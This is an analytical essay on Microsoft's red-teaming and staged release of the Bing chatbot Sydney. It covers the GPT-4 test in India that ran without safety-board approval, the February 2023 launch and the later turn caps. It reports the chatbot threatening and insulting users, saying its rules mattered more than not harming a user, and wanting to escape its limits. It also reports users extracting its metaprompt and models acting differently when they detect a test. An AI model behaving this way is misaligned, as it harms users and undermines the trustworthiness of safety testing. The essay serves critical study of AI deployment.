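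In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), the red team presents eight lessons from its experience and a scheme for describing attacks. It recommends imitating real attacks on whole products rather than relying only on safety scores for the model. It also admits that many questions about how to red-team remain open, and that there is "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current efforts work.

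Some of that scepticism comes from academic researchers. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and their colleagues (2024) surveyed recent cases and the research literature and found no settled view of what red-teaming means or what part it should play in regulation. They accept that companies may use it effectively in private, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", a show of safety that does little to protect anyone. This criticism applies only partly to Microsoft's method for Bing, because the company combined red-teaming with measurement and did not treat a list of faults as proof of safety.

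Microsoft's researchers have found serious flaws in common red-teaming metrics and in the use of one AI system to judge another, which was the central technique in the Bing tests. In the 2026 report, Microsoft acknowledges that such methods can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. Its researchers also found that some models behave differently when they detect a test, and are more likely to comply with harmful requests that testers present as hypothetical or free of consequences. A laboratory result may therefore not reflect real use, even if the testers asked the right question and labelled the answer correctly.

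Microsoft has responded with better tools and more outside help. Its *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes RAMPART, a tool that turns a red team's findings into tests developers can repeat each time a system changes. Old faults are then less likely to return unnoticed. Over the past year the company has also worked with ten outside firms on general risks, and with eight firms and government institutes on severe ones such as biological and chemical weapons. Outside testers are less likely to share the staff's assumptions, but the public benefits fully only if the testers can publish what they find.

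A low rate of harm after release would be the best sign that the safeguards work. In its 2025 report, Microsoft says that all of its AI incidents in 2024 involved people deliberately misusing its products or trying to get past their security, rather than malfunctions or ordinary use. That is encouraging, especially for a company with so many users, but the record covers only problems that someone noticed and Microsoft judged serious enough to count as incidents.

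## The Bing chatbot as a test of the approach

Microsoft began testing a Bing chat feature, code-named Sydney, in India in late 2020, more than two years before the launch that made it notorious. In February 2023, a company spokesperson told Semafor that the feature had run on earlier models and that lessons from India had helped shape the new Bing.

*'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) describes a complaint that Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. The chatbot Sydney had turned rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When she threatened to report the chatbot, it replied that no one would believe or help her, and added, "You are alone and powerless." Another user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. The forum's customer service representative did not understand the complaint and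 asked whether it had to do with Bing.

Fortune could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but the date makes a hoax unlikely. Willison points out in *Notes from Bing Chat* that Gupta wrote a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so she could not have been imitating the stories about Bing that appeared the following February. It is less clear which model wrote the replies, because Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India that year.

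### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft ran that GPT-4 test through Bing without clearance from the Deployment Safety Board, the joint committee that was supposed to review such models first. The public learned of it in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, spoke to The New York Times. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was his only specific complaint in the Times article, that he attributed it to what "some employees believed", and that Microsoft denied it.

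Microsoft later withdrew the denial, but accounts differ on when. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* places the admission after April 2026, when Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published their investigation of Altman in The New Yorker. This is almost two years too late. On 8 August 2024, Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of the US Congress, wrote to Altman that Microsoft had first denied the test and then reversed course, and asked what OpenAI had changed since "Microsoft's admission". They cited the Times article of 4 June for the reversal, which suggests that the newspaper updated the article after publication to include it. Microsoft therefore changed its account between early June and early August 2024, probably soon after the article appeared.

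OpenAI's directors had also heard about the test late and by chance. Altman did not tell them about it, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes Keach Hagey's reporting. Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman’s OpenAI ouster* (2025), which also draws on Hagey's book, describes the test as the first use of GPT-4 outside OpenAI's controlled environment. According to Farrow and Marantz's article, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, an employee stopped the director Tasha McCauley as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that the matter "was kind of completely ignored".

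These accounts may rely partly on the same people, since the former directors had good reason to talk to both sets of reporters. Microsoft's admission that GPT-4 was used in India before approval is better evidence, because it went against the company's interest and contradicted its earlier statement. Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI had advised against the test, but that claim has less support.

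Microsoft told the UK government in 2023 that GPT-4 had gone through the joint board's review. This could be true even if the review came after people in India had used the model, but a review that late could not have protected them.

A trial in one country looks like the first stage of an incremental release, and someone at Microsoft may have thought it too small to need the board's approval. If so, the trial's small scale replaced the review, when it should have been an extra protection. The early users in India also had less choice than the people who joined the waitlist in 2023, who knew they were trying something new. According to Madhyamam, the users in India did not know they were using GPT-4.

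Microsoft's denial also affects how far outsiders can trust the company's descriptions of its own procedures. The spokesman, Frank Shaw, may not have known about the test, in which case the company's records or internal communication were too poor for him to find out whether a required review had taken place. It would be worse if he knew about the test and denied it anyway.

### OpenAI's warning and the February launch

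The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* adds that the warning concerned the odd responses users might get from an inadequately trained version. Microsoft told TheWrap that it did not comment on "rumors or speculation".

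OpenAI had its own interests when it advised Microsoft. The two companies competed for some of the same customers, and OpenAI had opened ChatGPT to everyone only months before, at a speed that reportedly surprised Microsoft's employees, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. The Journal's story also appeared after the trouble at Bing, when people at OpenAI had good reason to emphasise their caution. Still, if the report is right, Microsoft received a specific warning from the company that knew the model best.

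Microsoft opened the limited preview on 7 February 2023. More than a million people joined the waitlist within 48 hours, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*. Users soon got the chatbot to reveal its code name and its metaprompt. One of them, Marvin von Hagen, posted the metaprompt's rules on Twitter. In a later chat, Bing referred to his post, called him a threat to its "integrity and confidentiality", and told him, "my rules are more important than not harming you".

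Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, had a similar experience. In an NPR report that the Boston broadcaster GBH carried, he described how the chatbot complained about past news coverage of its mistakes, insulted his appearance, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin.

The best-known conversation was with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, who published it on 16 February. The chatbot said that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the limits of a search engine, and that it loved him. It insisted that he was unhappily married. When Roose changed the subject and asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice and then declared its love again. Roose said on his podcast that he could not sleep that night.

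### Microsoft's response

A little over a week after the launch, Microsoft published its findings in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. The preview had reached people in 169 countries, and 71 percent of those who gave feedback on the AI-powered answers gave them a "thumbs up". The company also reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or give responses outside its "designed tone".

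Microsoft said that a very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Both explanations are plausible, since a language model produces each reply by continuing the whole conversation so far. After twenty exchanges about secret desires, it is likely to produce another message about them. But these explanations don't fully account for von Hagen's exchange or O'Brien's, in which the chatbot reacted to things people had written about it elsewhere. A chatbot connected to a search engine can bring hostile material into a conversation even if the user is polite.

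The 71 percent figure is a poor measure of safety. If one answer in 10,000 were threatening, and every user who received one disapproved, the approval rate would fall by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. The figure shows that most people who gave feedback liked the answers, which was useful to Microsoft but had little to do with Sydney.

Within days of Roose's article, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. In *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, the company said most people found what they wanted within five turns and only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Bing began declining questions about Sydney or its own feelings, replying that it preferred not to continue the conversation.

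The cap was a sensible emergency measure because it was quick to apply, barely affected most users, and stopped conversations well before the fifteenth question. It did not repair the model, which might have behaved just as badly in a longer chat. Endicott reports in *Everything new for Bing* that Microsoft soon raised the cap from 6 turns per conversation to 10, with a new daily limit of 120. Microsoft also said that it was experimenting with even longer sessions. Ten turns was still below the length at which Microsoft had found trouble, so at least this step was consistent with its own findings.

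### Whether Microsoft could have known

Kevin Scott told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, similarly told NPR that a company has to test with customers to find these scenarios. Gupta was a member of the public, not a laboratory tester, so her experience supports the premise that real use reveals faults that developers miss. But her complaint undermines the suggestion that Microsoft had no way to learn of the problem before February 2023.

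Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, first said that there had been nothing to learn. "Sydney was running in several markets for a year with no one complaining," he wrote on Twitter, adding that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that the team seemed to have missed some examples. His first statement was probably sincere, which makes the episode more worrying for incremental release. The method relies on the company noticing signs of harm, yet Parakhin believed there were none while complaints were on Microsoft's own forum. Semafor's reporter thought that executives could be forgiven for missing a few forum posts. That is fair to Parakhin, but Microsoft needed someone whose job was to read them.

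Microsoft's researchers could have designed a laboratory test from a single complaint. The program they used to play the part of a user could ask thirty questions as easily as three. They could have had it compare Bing to another robot, threaten to report Bing, and keep going. The test might not have reproduced Gupta's conversation, but the researchers had reason to look for hostility under provocation. In 2016, users had provoked Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay into racist remarks, and the company had taken it offline in less than a day. Scott said that this failure had pushed the company to solve such problems.

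Mehdi told NPR that Microsoft had not expected people to hold hours-long conversations that strayed into personal territory. This is more believable than the claim that the problem was impossible to catch before release. The testers had probably imagined people using a search engine, and search sessions are short. A limited preview is a good way to correct that kind of mistake, but this one was larger than necessary. Microsoft said that about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages, so 10,000 testers holding one conversation each would have produced about 100 of that length. That would probably have been enough to reveal a problem that appeared so readily in long chats.

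Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, similarly criticized the scale of the release. He accepted that a company has to compromise, because trying to anticipate every interaction could take so long that a competitor would release a product first, and he said that the right place to draw the line was "very unclear". But he thought Microsoft had clearly got it wrong, and he told NPR that this was not a responsible way to release a product that would interact with so many people.

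The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) repeated its recommendation that Microsoft and OpenAI test products more cautiously in the laboratory before releasing them. The Decoder's coverage of the launch presented the opposing view that large AI models may benefit society only if companies develop them together with society, and that the Bing chatbot might hasten AI rules. This view has some merit, because Roose's article showed a great many people how strangely a chatbot could behave, which no internal test would have done. But the public can take part in such an experiment only if the company tells people about it, and Microsoft did not at first reveal even that it had tested Sydney in India.

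### Harm and wider access

The known harm to users in February was modest. Roose and O'Brien were upset, but both were technology reporters who understood that they were talking to a program, and both could stop. Coverage of the launch describes no lasting injury. A lonely or suicidal person might have reacted differently to a message like the one Gupta received, and a waitlist does not keep such people out.

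Mehdi called the bad conversations "literally a handful of examples" among, by then, a million testers. But he was describing the cases Microsoft knew of, and most people who have an unpleasant chat do not publish it. Trouble began at 15 questions, so at least the 1 percent of conversations with 50 or more messages were long enough to be at risk. If each tester had held only one conversation before the cap, at least 10,000 conversations would have been long enough. Most may have gone well. Microsoft could have searched its records for hostile replies and published the rate, which would have been much more informative than a count of newspaper stories.

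Some effects reached people outside the preview. Gary Marcus accused Microsoft of forcing Google to abandon its caution to keep up. If he was right, the first stage of one company's careful release made other companies less careful, and a count of harms to Bing's users would not include that effect. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the testing in India had permanent effects because it put the idea of Sydney into the text that later models learn from. The transcripts and commentary of February 2023 must have added far more such text than a few forum posts did. It is hard to say how much this text has influenced any later model, but Microsoft could not withdraw it, even though it could change Bing.

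On 22 February, six days after Roose's article, Microsoft brought the chatbot to phones, as the Associated Press' *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes* (2023) reported. The cap was already in place, so the company had dealt with the most visible problem, but it had had little time to learn whether the cap was enough. A day earlier, Jordi Ribas, the vice president for search and AI, had written that his team still needed to work on reducing inaccuracies and preventing "offensive and harmful content". Under a strict reading of incremental release, this unfinished work would have been a reason to wait, but Microsoft seems to have required only that the worst problem be under control.

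### Did the first Bing model have RLHF?

According to Duhigg's article, Microsoft trained its version of GPT-4 with RLHF, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers. Gwern Branwen objected that this did not fit the public behaviour of the early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney. Its replies were argumentative and sulky and included declarations of love, whereas models trained this way tend to be bland and polite. Branwen also understood The Wall Street Journal to have reported that Microsoft released Sydney without safety training.

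Branwen considered two explanations. Duhigg's sources at Microsoft might have been unclear about the order of events, describing training that the company did only after Sydney had embarrassed it. Or Microsoft might have used RLHF before the launch, but so badly that nobody could tell. Branwen thought the first explanation more likely, because Scott's remarks about experimenting in public suggested that Microsoft added protections only after users had shown they were needed.

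The argument from Microsoft's attitude is weak, because Scott was talking about pictures of empty shelves, and for Bing the company had built filters and measured several kinds of harm before the launch. The amount of work involved does not show when the training happened either. If 300 workers each compared 100 pairs of answers a day, they would make 300,000 comparisons in ten working days, about the scale Duhigg describes. Microsoft could therefore have done the training before February or soon afterwards.

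The Journal's reporting, as Engadget and TheWrap relay it, is also milder than Branwen's version. A warning against using GPT-4 "without further training" implies that the model needed more training, but the model could already have had some RLHF.

It is also possible that Microsoft used RLHF competently before the launch, but on the wrong kind of conversation. In Duhigg's description, the workers judged answers to individual questions. Such training can teach a model to answer a delicate question about children and sex with care. It would teach the model much less about what to write after two hours of talk about its secret wishes, when the earlier messages have already set a strange tone. This would explain why the chatbot could help a user with rakes and also write unhinged messages about love in the same conversation. It would also mean that nobody needs to have misled Duhigg.

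The chatbot's behaviour could mean that the RLHF came too late or that it was too narrow, and the passages quoted from Duhigg's article don't say when it took place. A reader could easily conclude from the article that RLHF had made the model well-behaved before its public release, but the chatbot's behaviour is strong evidence against that. Microsoft could largely settle whether the training was late or too narrow by saying when the workers made their comparisons and which version of the model was trained on them. Without those details, Duhigg's account is good evidence that Microsoft used RLHF on GPT-4 at some point, but it gives little reason to think the training protected people who used Bing in February 2023.
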